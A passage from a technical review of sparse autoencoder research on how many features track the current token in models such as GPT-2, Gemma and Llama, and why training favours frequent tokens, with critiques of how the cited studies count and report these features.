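The purity and complete-word rules filter out many more features, and the null model covers neither rule. There is better evidence that most of the 364 features are token-identity features, as Cho and colleagues say. Neuronpedia's automated description contains the top token for 64% of them, compared with 8% of other features. Their decoder vectors are also 4.7 times as similar to one another as those of the other features in the layer. But this evidence concerns the features that passed, so it can't show how many token-identity features the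 criteria missed.

### Percentages of what?

Cho and colleagues calculate their percentages by dividing the number of qualifying features across all layers by the total number of features in one layer's dictionary. For GPT-2 small, this gives 364 / 24,576, or 1.48%. The 12 dictionaries together have 294,912 features, so only 0.12% of features qualify. With this method, the percentage for a 12-layer model could reach 1,200%. It is therefore a coincidence that their 29.2% is close to the 30% from Dooms and Wilhelm's single-token test, which covers one layer.

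The same convention affects the comparison between models. The reported share falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. If all three were calculated in the same way, these shares correspond to 364, about 77 and about 23 features. The Gemma models have 26 and 42 layers, so dividing by the number of features across all layers makes the fall steeper, from 0.12% to 0.018% and 0.003%.

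Model size may not explain why the share of features that only track the current token differs between the models. The GPT-2 SAEs have an expansion factor of 32, while those for the two Gemma models have factors of about 7 and 5. When Cho and colleagues reduced the factor from 32 to 4 on GPT-2, the share fell from 1.48% to 0.8%. The tokenizer, the training text and the type of SAE also differ between GPT-2 and Gemma. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that three data points can't establish a trend, and they treat the comparison between the two Gemma models as the cleanest.

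They also report a steeper fall for layer 0 alone, from 1.35% to 0.50% and then 0.01%. The 0.50% is inconsistent with their overall figure, because in a dictionary of 16,384 features it equals 82 features, more than the 77 that the overall figure implies for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The number 82 does appear in their results from a second detection method, which compares decoder vectors with token embeddings. By that method, Gemma 2 9B has 76 such features in layer 0, or 0.46%, so the fall between the two Gemma models almost disappears.

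### The missing features in Llama

Cho and colleagues found the largest contrast between GemmaScope and LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They report that single-token features are 46 times as common in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama 3.1 8B, where they found almost none. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier abstract covering 3.5 million features from five models, gives the same ratio for layer 0 only. The ratio seems to be based on very few features. Counts of 23 in Gemma 2 9B and one in Llama would give exactly this ratio, since (23 / 16,384) / (1 / 32,768) = 46.

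The near-absence of these features in LlamaScope may be an artefact of the gap threshold. LlamaScope's developers converted its SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU, which Cho and colleagues say changed the distribution of activations. They report gap ratios of up to 0.76 for GemmaScope but only 0.17 for LlamaScope, so a threshold of 0.3 excludes virtually every LlamaScope feature, whatever it detects.

Their second method computes the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and the embedding of every token, without using activation strengths, then applies the gap formula to the two highest similarities. A feature qualifies if its gap is in the top 1% for its layer and its highest similarity is above 0.2. This method finds 2,872 features in LlamaScope. All of them fired on their token at least once in 4,096 passages, and deleting the feature lowered the model's score for the token in 88%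 of cases. The features that the first method missed therefore exist.

Cho and colleagues give their share as 0.27%, this time dividing by the number of features in all 32 layers. Dividing by the number in one layer, as they did for GPT-2, would give 8.8%.

The top-1% rule sets a ceiling on the count, so even the 2,872 is not an estimate of how many such features there are. In a layer with 32,768 features, at most about 328 can qualify, and layer 1 has exactly 328. The same ceiling affects a comparison of eight types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where six had shares between 0.92% and 0.99%. The rule would produce nearly equal shares just below 1% even if the true numbers were very different, so these shares are weak evidence for Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of activation function makes little difference to prevalence in the middle layers.

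Liu and Deng's test of encoder vectors has no such ceiling within each layer. Averaged over all layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 8.9% of features had an encoder vector that matched a coherent group of token embeddings. The average ranged from 3.2% with stricter thresholds to 12.5% with looser ones. These are mostly features for groups of related tokens, such as spelling variants, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a count of single words. The result still makes it unlikely that SAEs for Llama contain almost no features that detect tokens.

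### Counts from running text

Another approach is to run the model on ordinary text and measure how each feature's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Ma and colleagues found that between 30% and 78% of the features they had ranked highest for reasoning got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires, which is low when the feature fires on only a few different tokens, and reports two main groups of features, one narrow and one broad. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead counts only features whose strong activations share a concept that no rule about wording can explain.

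A feature whose activation is concentrated on a few tokens isn't necessarily a token-identity feature. The "Golden Gate" feature, for example, gets all its activation from one token but depends on context. Excluding such features requires a score like $s_i$, which also counts the token's occurrences where the feature doesn't activate. None of the estimates here uses such a score, so even the careful ones probably include some context features.

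### Almost half and about one percent

The table gives shares of the features in the SAEs examined, except where it says otherwise.

| Source | SAEs | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Fires on at least one isolated token | 76% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Also fires on one of those tokens in text | about 50% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Also fires in text on the strongest of them | about 30% |
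| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 small | Reconstructs common single tokens | 35–45% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 small | Reconstructs common bigrams | almost 70% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 small, layer 8, 21 features | Hand label names a token or set of tokens | 62% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | Gap 0.2, purity 0.5 | 2.4% (reported as 29.2%) |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | Gap 0.3, purity 0.6, complete word | 0.12% (reported as 1.48%) |
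| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Decoder vector points to one token | 0.27%, with a ceiling near 1% |
| Liu and Deng | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | Encoder vector matches a group of tokens | 8.9% |

"Almost half" and "about one percent" can both be right because they describe different sets of features. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate includes features for word fragments, punctuation and sets of tokens, whether or not one activation stands out above the rest. Cho and colleagues count only features for one complete word whose activations drop sharply after the strongest one. A feature for "weeks", "months" and "years", or one that fires equally strongly at every "told", therefore counts only toward Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate.

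The broader count better measures how much of a dictionary goes to the current token, because a feature for "Ste" or for a set of tokens takes up an entry just as a feature for "told" does. A reasonable estimate for layer 8 of GPT-2 small is 30% to 50% of features, though this is probably somewhat too high because it includes features that fire on a token only in certain contexts. The estimate covers only one layer of a small model, with a dictionary half as large as the vocabulary.

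## How much of an activation is its current token

An SAE learns the features that best reconstruct a model's activations, so a dictionary full of token-identity features suggests that the activations consist largely of token information. At layer 0, activations contain only token identity and position, but each later layer can change this. *TIDE* (2026) points out that a language model receives a token's identity only once, at the embedding, whereas many models supply its position again at every attention layer. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that even deep in the model, an activation still resembles the one its current token would produce without context.

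### The token subspace

Dooms and Wilhelm call the part of an activation that encodes its token the token subspace. To estimate it for a token $v$, they use the activation from their single-token test, in which $v$ follows only the beginning-of-sequence marker. This is the token's unigram activation, which we can write as

$$u_\ell(v) = e_v + g_\ell(v)$$

where $e_v$ is the token's embedding and $g_\ell(v)$ is everything that the first $\ell$ layers add when only the marker comes before it. When the same token occurs in running text, its activation is

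$$x_t = u_\ell(v_t) + r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the difference that the earlier text makes. (Despite the name, the token subspace is in practice a single vector for each token.) The claim is that $x_t$ and $u_\ell(v_t)$ point in similar directions, even in late layers.

Comparing activations with the raw embedding $e_v$ gives a very different result. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the residual stream into the embedding and everything the layers have added. The embedding has a length of about 3.1, while the added part grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23, and the two have a cosine similarity of about −0.35. The paper interprets this negative value as a sign that context overwrites token identity. If the similarity is about −0.35 at both layers, the cosine similarity between the whole activation and the embedding falls from about 0.15 at layer 1 to −0.03 at layer 23.

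But it counts all of $g_\ell(v_t) + r_t$ as context, including everything the model computes from the token alone, such as a new vector that the feed-forward blocks produce at every "told". *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) has the same limitation. It looks up the token embedding closest to each activation and finds that activations become hard to identify from layer 8 on. That lookup can miss a token whose vector has moved to a new direction, but a lookup among unigram activations from the same layer could still find it.

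### The nearest-unigram test

Dooms and Wilhelm recorded the activation at the last token of about 38,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long. At every layer, they counted how often the closest unigram activation in the whole vocabulary was that of the prompt's last token. They counted a token as a match even if it differed from the last token in capitalisation or surrounding spaces. The closest activation matched more than 20% of the time at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, compared with about 52,000 for the others.

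A random guess among 52,000 tokens would be right 0.002% of the time. Always guessing the most common token is a stronger baseline, but it would be right for only a few percent of the tokens in ordinary English text.

In some layers, the match is much better than 20%. For GPT-2 small, one of them later reported that the closest unigram activation belonged to the correct token 77% of the time at layer 5 and 35% at layer 10, though the trained vectors of a tokenized SAE do better still. The token becomes harder to recognise with depth, but some of the misses may be tokens similar to the correct one. *TIDE* describes rare tokens of the same kind, such as "1847" and "1851" or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", whose activations can become almost indistinguishable in similar contexts, so the closest unigram activation could easily belong to the wrong year or drug.

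Activations computed from only the last few tokens become more similar to the full-context activations as more of the preceding text is included. Dooms and Wilhelm found that in GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation at every layer.

They say that the model doesn't predict as well from these approximations as from the original activations. Even when two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is 31% as long as the whole activation. If later layers use that part to determine whose name should come next, losing it could ruin the prediction.

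### Directions that all activations share

A high cosine similarity can also have little to do with the token. Suppose that every activation at some layer contains the same vector of length 3, plus a part of length 1 that varies. If the varying parts of two activations are perpendicular to each other and to the shared vector, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.90$$

even though they have nothing in common beyond what every activation has. Now suppose that half of the varying part's length, 0.5, lies in the direction specific to "told". The activation's similarity to the unigram activation of "told" is then (9 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.95, compared with 0.90 for an unrelated token. If we subtract the shared vector first, the two similarities are 0.50 and 0.

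As a control, Dooms and Wilhelm also measure similarity to the unigram activation of the prompt's first token, which should have little to do with the last token. The difference between the first-token and last-token similarities is better evidence than either value alone.

Real models can have much stronger shared directions than the one in this example. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* describes massive activations, in which a few tokens have extreme values in a few dimensions and their representations become nearly constant. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), these tokens' activations are ten to a hundred times as long as any others, and the first token of every text is one of them. This is a good reason to put the marker before the token when computing a unigram activation. Without the marker, the token would come first, and its activation might look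 much like any other first token's.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. They repeated the calculation without the first position, and again without special tokens such as the marker.

| Model | All positions | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
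|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, this dominance comes almost entirely from the first position. The massive activation there can't explain Dooms and Wilhelm's GPT-2 results, because they compare an activation from the end of a long prompt with one from just after the marker, and neither is in the first position. In Pythia and Qwen, leaving out the first position changes little, which suggests that tokens elsewhere also have massive activations. High cosine similarities in such models should be interpreted more cautiously.

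Even for GPT-2, a shared direction could inflate the similarities. Principal component analysis subtracts the average activation before measuring variance, so the table would not show a vector that all ordinary tokens share, like the one of length 3 in the example. Subtracting the average from both activations before comparing them would remove the shared vector, but Dooms and Wilhelm don't report doing so.

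Massive activations also make shares of variance misleading. If the current token explained half of the variance outside GPT-2's first principal component, that would be only 1.7% of the total variance. SAE scores have the same problem. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

A shared vector has little effect on the nearest-unigram result because it raises the similarity to every unigram activation by about the same amount. In the example, "told" is still the closest, at 0.95 to 0.90. The trigram result is weaker because it depends on the size of the similarity. The increase with each extra token is better evidence, since a shared vector would be present from the first token on and so wouldn't explain it.

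Delisle and Tan also have evidence that doesn't depend on cosine similarity. They used linear regression to predict several quantities from middle-layer activations, including the logarithm of the current token's frequency in the training sample. With the first principal component removed, the activations predicted log frequency with an $R^2$ of about 0.92 to 0.94 in all eight models. The first component alone gave an $R^2$ of at most 0.014. Predicting a token's frequency is less specific than identifying the token from the whole vocabulary, but the result shows that linear regression can recover information about the current token from outside the first component.

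### Single-token features in untrained networks

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so token information might survive even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find interpretable features in such networks. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one case throughout the model and in the other everywhere except the embedding and output matrices.

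In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector at every position in place of the token's embedding, so a word such as "told" had a different embedding each time it occurred.

The SAEs for the trained and randomised models had similar automated interpretability scores, especially in the larger models, while the control scored near chance. To find out whether the features differed in kind, Heap and colleagues measured token distribution entropy. For feature $i$, they took the passages in which it fires most strongly and calculated each token's share of its total activation:

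$$p_i(v) = \frac{\sum_{t:\, v_t = v} z_{t,i}}{\sum_t z_{t,i}} \qquad\qquad H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v) \log p_i(v)$$

Here $v_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $z_{t,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ there. A feature that fires only on "told" has an entropy of zero. One that divides its activation equally among "weeks", "months" and "years" has an entropy of $\log 3$, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. The "Golden Gate" feature would also have an entropy of zero, so a low entropy doesn't rule out dependence on context.

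Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later features depend less on particular tokens. It was generally lower in the randomised models, and their features did not become more complex with depth. In the control, entropy was high throughout.

Context made almost no difference to how strongly two features from the 6.9-billion-parameter model fired. Before training, layer 12 had a feature for "trainers" that fired at a strength of 13.0 to 13.1 whether the word referred to tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. In the version with all its weights randomised, layer 20 had a feature for "Stark" that fired at 77.5 to 80 on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

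Massive activations probably do not cause these features. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component of Pythia-160M's activations accounted for up to 93% of the variance after training, but only about 4% to 5% in randomly initialised versions.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve sparse structure already present in their input, and they show how this works for a linear layer. If an activation is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

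$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. The current token is an extreme case of this sparse structure, because exactly one item in the vocabulary is present at each position. Random weights map "told" to a new direction, but it is the same direction every time, so an SAE can learn it. Feed-forward blocks are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found similar behaviour in small random networks with ReLU. They leave open whether random layers only preserve the structure or also strengthen it.

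Single-token features can therefore arise without any learned computation in the language model. They need a consistent vector for each token, layers that don't erase it, and an SAE trained on text. The consistent vector seems essential, because in the control, which lacked it, even the trained model's features were spread over many tokens. So finding a feature for "told" in layer 8 of GPT-2 isn't evidence that the model has learned to represent "told" there.

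The model may still use that information, and SAEs may find much else in a trained model. Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticising average scores, which hide the difference between simple and complex features. Some features in the trained model fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, whereas in the randomised versions the features that matched their descriptions well tended to fire on only a few tokens.

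### The change between layers 0 and 1

Layer 0 contains 91% of the single-token features in GPT-2 small, by Cho and colleagues' strict definition. Layer 1 contains another 17, and no later layer has more than four.

They report a much more even distribution for Gemma 2 2B, with only 3% in layer 0. But they counted those features with their decoder-vector method, whose top-1% rule caps the count at about 164 per layer. Layers 1 to 3 have 149 to 157 each, so the cap may be making the distribution look more even than it is.

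In GPT-2, the dictionaries also change sharply between the first two layers. Cho and colleagues took the 50 main directions of the decoder vectors at each layer and measured the overlap between neighbouring layers:

$$\mathrm{align}(\ell, \ell+1) = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \cos \theta_i$$

The angles $\theta_i$ measure how far apart the two sets of directions are, so the result is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. The overlap is 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and generally above 0.9 after that. Two random sets of 50 directions in 768 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.22, so the main directions of the first two dictionaries are almost unrelated. Between layers 0 and 1, 87% of individual features also have no counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, compared with 16% between layers 1 and 2.

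This fits Cho and colleagues' explanation, in which attention starts to mix in other tokens after layer 0. But the first block also has a feed-forward network, which could give each token a new vector without using any context. The two dictionaries would then look just as different, even if the token were still as easy to identify.

Two results suggest that at least part of the change happens without context. Single-token features keep their directions better than other features do. Their similarity to their closest match in layer 1 is 10.7 standard deviations above chance, compared with 4.0 for the rest. At layer 5, long after the change, the closest unigram activation still identifies the exact token 77% of the time. Running each token through the first block with only the marker before it, and comparing the result with its embedding, would show how much of the change is independent of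 context.

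## Why training favours frequent tokens

A consistent vector for each token gives an SAE something to learn. But activations also contain information about context, and a dictionary of 24,576 features has no room for everything. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the preference for tokens to a class imbalance, meaning that some kinds of input turn up in the training data vastly more often than others. Their argument has five steps:

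1. Text repeats short n-grams far more often than it repeats any particular long passage.
2. An activation resembles the one that its last token, or its last few tokens, would produce alone.
3. The training loss is an average over positions, so an error on a common token counts every time the token occurs.
4. A feature is therefore worth roughly the share of positions at which it fires, times the squared error it removes there.
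5. The dictionary has a limited number of places, so training fills them with the most valuable features, and common tokens come first.

The argument needs the resemblance in step 2 because activations repeat exactly at very few positions. Right after the beginning-of-sequence marker, the activation depends on a single token, so every training text that starts with "The" produces the same one. At the next position it depends on two tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion combinations, and a few positions later almost every activation is unique. Dooms and Wilhelm trained their own SAEs on texts of 256 tokens, so only about one example in 256 was an exact copy of a unigram activation. A common token gets most of its weight from the remaining positions, where its activations differ but still resemble one another.

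### N-gram counts and reconstruction errors

Dooms and Wilhelm measured the imbalance by counting n-grams in OpenWebText, a public collection of web page text. They report that about 2,000 n-grams are over-represented by more than a million to one.

Such a ratio makes context look rarer than it is. A particular 50-token passage may occur only once in the corpus, but an SAE doesn't need a feature for each passage. A single feature for news reports could fire in a million passages that share no long n-gram. Common tokens have an enormous advantage over specific long contexts, but not necessarily over broad topics, some of which cover more positions than most words do.

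The reconstruction errors of trained SAEs are more direct evidence. Dooms and Wilhelm passed isolated tokens through Bloom's SAEs for layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 small. The more often a token occurs in OpenWebText, the lower its reconstruction error and the fewer features fire for it. We would expect this if each common token has its own feature and the SAE has to reconstruct rare tokens from several features that fit them less well. Dooms and Wilhelm compare this pattern to the behaviour of other models trained on squared error, which tend to underestimate rare values when the training data are unbalanced.

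The error also falls with frequency for the 92,000 most common bigrams, but less steeply. One reason is that few bigrams are as common as the most common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm also suggest that single-token features already reconstruct much of the activation, because the most common bigrams, such as " of the" and " in the", consist of very common tokens. If a feature for " the" reconstructs most of the activation at the end of " of the", a separate feature for the bigram can only reduce the remaining error. In later layers, though, more features respond to common bigrams than to single tokens, presumably because attention has by then added information about the preceding token.

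These are correlations, and frequency may not be their only cause. For example, if common tokens had shorter activations, their squared errors would tend to be smaller even in an SAE with the same relative error on every token. Dividing each squared error by the squared length of the activation would remove this effect.

A stronger test is to change the frequencies and train again. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes such an experiment, though with a topic instead of a token. An SAE with 34 million features, trained on the Claude 3 Sonnet model, had few features specific to biological weapons. The most relevant features for harmful biology prompts concerned materials for making bombs and drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, the feature that best predicted these prompts fired on text about modifying pathogens.

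Since only the SAE's training data changed, the language model can't account for the difference. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary and gives no feature counts, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size. The result also shows that the imbalance extends beyond tokens, because a topic gets more detailed features when it becomes more common in that data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes how SAEs learn what is frequent in pretraining data and miss rare concepts from a specialised field.

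### What a feature is worth

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a formal version of steps 3 to 5. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few components, such as a token's vector or the direction for a topic. Component $i$ is present at a share $p_i$ of positions, and the SAE assigns $n_i$ of its $N$ features to it. Training then amounts to choosing the assignment that minimises

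$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on component $i$ when it is present and has $n_i$ features. In the simplest case, every component is a single direction that always has a strength of 1. One feature is then enough to rebuild it, and a second adds nothing. The best assignment gives one feature to each of the $N$ most frequent components, so widening the SAE adds components in decreasing order of frequency. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work, in which SAEs learned features for concepts roughly in the order of how often the concepts occurred.

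Real components also differ in size. If component $i$ has length $m_i$, leaving it out costs $m_i^2$ whenever it is present. With a feature for it, the L1 penalty makes the best strength $m_i - \lambda/2$, as in the earlier example where strengths of 3 and 1 shrank to 2.9 and 0.9. Subtracting the loss with the feature from the loss without it gives the saving per position:

$$V_i = p_i \left( m_i - \frac{\lambda}{2} \right)^2$$

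as long as $m_i$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. When the penalty is small, this is close to $p_i m_i^2$, the frequency times the squared error removed.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the penalty. A common token occurs at 2% of positions and contributes a vector with a squared length of 4. A topic is present at 0.05% of positions and contributes a vector with a squared length of 9.

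| Component | Share of positions | Squared error removed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common token | 0.02 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Topic | 0.0005 | 9 | 0.0045 |
| Common token, if a table already supplies 80% of its vector | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0032 |

The topic has the larger vector, but the token's feature saves almost 18 times as much because the token is 40 times as common. Suppose a lookup table, like the one Dooms and Wilhelm add to their autoencoder, supplies 80% of the token's vector. The remaining 20% has a squared length of $0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.16$, so a feature for it would save only 0.0032, which is less than the topic's feature would save.

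The topic's feature saves more than the token's only when the table supplies more than about 76% of the token's vector. If the table supplied half of the vector, a feature for the rest would still save 0.02, more than four times as much as the topic's feature.

Even without a lookup table, a feature for a less common token may reduce error less than a topic feature does. The "told" feature in GPT-2 fires at 0.042% of positions, so with the same squared length of 4, it would reduce the average squared error by about 0.0017. An SAE with 24,576 features may well have room for both. But for words like "told", the imbalance argument depends heavily on how large the token's vector is and how rare the competing contexts are. The argument is most convincing for the few hundred most common tokens.

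### When directions overlap and detection fails

The example assumes that the token and topic directions are perpendicular, so a feature for one removes none of the error from the other. Michaud and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that real features violate it. For example, the directions for related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" are not perpendicular.

Suppose two equally common tokens have vectors with a squared length of 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.7. A single feature pointing midway between them removes 85% of the squared error from both. If each token occurs at a share $p$ of positions, the shared feature removes an average of $0.85 \times 8p = 6.8p$ per position, while two separate features would remove $8p$. Adding the second feature therefore removes only $1.2p$ more. When $p$ is 2%, this is 0.024, which is more than the 0.0045 that a topic feature removes.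 When $p$ is 0.2%, it is only 0.0024, so the topic feature reduces the error more.

So we should expect very common tokens to have their own features and less common ones to share a feature with similar tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm describe this pattern in Bloom's SAEs, and it would explain why one feature covers "weeks", "months" and "years".

The example also assumes that each feature fires exactly when its component is present. If the topic's feature fired at only half of the positions where the topic is present, its saving would drop to 0.00225, and the token would come first again even with the table. A token is probably easier to detect than a topic, because it contributes a similar vector each time, while a topic may show up strongly in some words and hardly at all in others.

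Overlapping directions also make detection harder. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have encoders that compute each feature's strength from a single dot product. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such encoder can always give the correct probability that a component is present when the component's direction partly overlaps with another's, because the same evidence could come from either one. This affects tokens and topics alike, so it makes the savings less certain without clearly favouring either.

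### Rare features also learn more slowly

The saving determines which features the best possible dictionary would contain, but training may not reach that dictionary. Frequency also affects how quickly each feature improves. A decoder vector changes only in response to examples where its feature fires. Vafaii and colleagues show that a feature's average gradient is proportional to $\rho$, the share of positions where the feature is active. If two decoder vectors are equally wrong, the one for the rarer feature therefore receives the smaller correction.

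They calculate the size of this effect when frequencies follow a power law, $\rho_i = c\, i^{-\alpha}$. With ordinary gradient descent and $K$ features, the slowest direction takes at least $K^\alpha$ times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. Word frequencies in English roughly follow Zipf's law, in which $\alpha$ is 1. If the frequencies of the 24,576 features in a GPT-2 dictionary did too, the slowest direction would take at least 24,576 times as long.

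Most SAEs are trained with the Adam optimiser, which partly compensates for rarity by scaling each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradients. In a simplified version of Adam, the lower bound falls to $K^{\alpha/2}$, or about 157 in this example. Both figures assume that the feature strengths stay fixed while the decoder learns. In real training, the encoder and decoder change together, so the ratios roughly indicate the size of the problem but don't predict training time.

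Training for longer would help rare features catch up, but it would not change how much each feature can reduce the loss, so it would not make a feature worth including in the best dictionary if it wasn't already.

Vafaii and colleagues also built BeFOND, an SAE whose decoder updates correct for frequency. They tested it on synthetic data with 16,384 known components, using the same number of features, and it detected the rarest quarter of the components better than any standard design they tried. This result fits their explanation, but BeFOND also replaces the encoder with repeated updates that let overlapping features compete, so the frequency correction may account for only part of the improvement.

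### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues give a separate reason why SAEs might prefer tokens, one that doesn't depend on how common they are. They model an activation as a stable cue plus content that varies:

$$h = a\, v_1 + b\, g$$

The direction $v_1$ is fixed, while the vector $g$ is random and spreads evenly over $k - 1$ other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. In the paper's application, the cue is a word such as "wait" that recurs in step-by-step reasoning, and $g$ represents the many ways of phrasing the same reasoning. The cue could equally be the current token's vector, with the surrounding text supplying the variation.

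They then give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, all perpendicular. Without a sparsity penalty, this dictionary would rebuild $h$ exactly. Their Theorem 3.1 says how much of the varied part survives once there is an L1 penalty of $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2 \right] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

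Here $z_{2:k}$ contains the strengths of all the features except the cue's. The varied part has an expected squared length of $b^2$, and the left side is the expected squared length of what the SAE recovers from it. For fixed $\lambda$ and $b$, the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

The penalty reduces the size of every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller coordinate to zero. The cue is a single coordinate of size $a$, so it shrinks by $\lambda/2$ only once. The varied part may be just as long, but it is spread over $k-1$ coordinates, each typically only about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in size. When there are many directions, nearly all of these coordinates fall below $\lambda/2$ and become zero.

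For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, with 100 directions for the varied part. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The other coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1, so fewer than 5% of them exceed the threshold of 0.2, and those that do are also reduced by 0.2. The theorem limits the surviving share of the varied part's squared length to at most 5.4%, and the exact figure is about 1.2%. With 400 directions, the bound is below 0.01%.

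A TopK SAE doesn't shrink strengths, but it also has trouble with content that is spread over many directions. For this case, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of the varied part that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1} \Big( 2 \log\big(2(k-1)\big) + 2 \Big)$$

where $K$ is the number of features that may be active. The bound is loose at realistic sizes. With 30 active features and 700 directions, close to the 768 that GPT-2 small has, it allows up to 71%. The true share in this model is about 25%, because the 30 largest coordinates are much larger than average. The SAE still loses three quarters of the varied part, while a cue of the same total length is virtually certain to be among the 30.

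How far this explains token-identity features depends on how activations represent context. In the model, the varied part has no sparse structure, which is the hardest possible case for an SAE. If a passage's topic has a single stable direction, like the "news report" direction in the earlier example, it survives as easily as a token does. The theorem therefore implies that training favours stable directions over diffuse content, and tokens over context only where context is diffuse. Heap and colleagues' control experiment, which removed each token's stable vector, fits this reading.

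The theorem also simplifies by assuming a perfect dictionary. Ma and colleagues analyse how an SAE would set feature strengths given that dictionary, but don't explain how training arrives at one. A real dictionary also has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so it can include extra features for recurring combinations, such as "'told' in a news report". Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of training.

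The two effects would reinforce each other. A common token has a high $p_i$, and the penalty removes only a small part of its vector's length because the vector is concentrated in one direction. The penalty removes most of the value of diffuse context, however often that context occurs.

### Do the most common tokens get features?

In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues find that 66.5% of the features that meet their single-token criteria are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, a range they call a "Goldilocks zone", compared with 26.7% of the other features. Only 5.7% of the single-token features are for the 1,000 most common tokens, compared with 20.4% of the others. This seems to conflict with the idea that common tokens come first, because the most common ones should then all have features.

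These percentages don't account for how many tokens each range contains. GPT-2's vocabulary has 1,000 tokens in the top range, 9,000 in the middle one and about 40,000 below that. The last two columns of the table show each percentage divided by the number of tokens in its range, scaled so that the value for the rarest tokens is 1.

| Frequency rank | Share of single-token features | Share of other features | Single-token features per token, relative | Other features per token, relative |
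|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% | 8 | 16 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% | 11 | 2 |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% | 1 | 1 |

The most common tokens are about eight times as likely as the rarest to have a single-token feature, and only slightly less likely than those in the middle. The other features make up almost 99% of the dictionary and are distributed as expected from the imbalance argument. Among these, the top 1,000 tokens have about seven times as many features each as tokens in the middle range and 16 times as many as the rest.

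The finding therefore contradicts the argument much less than it seems to. Cho and colleagues also reject the hypothesis that single-token features are distributed in proportion to token frequency, but the argument doesn't imply that they are. One good feature is enough for a token with a fixed vector, however common the token is.

It is still puzzling that the top range isn't clearly ahead and that so few of its tokens have single-token features. Of the 331 single-token features in layer 0, only about 19 (5.7%) are for the 1,000 tokens in this range. There are several possible explanations, all untested.

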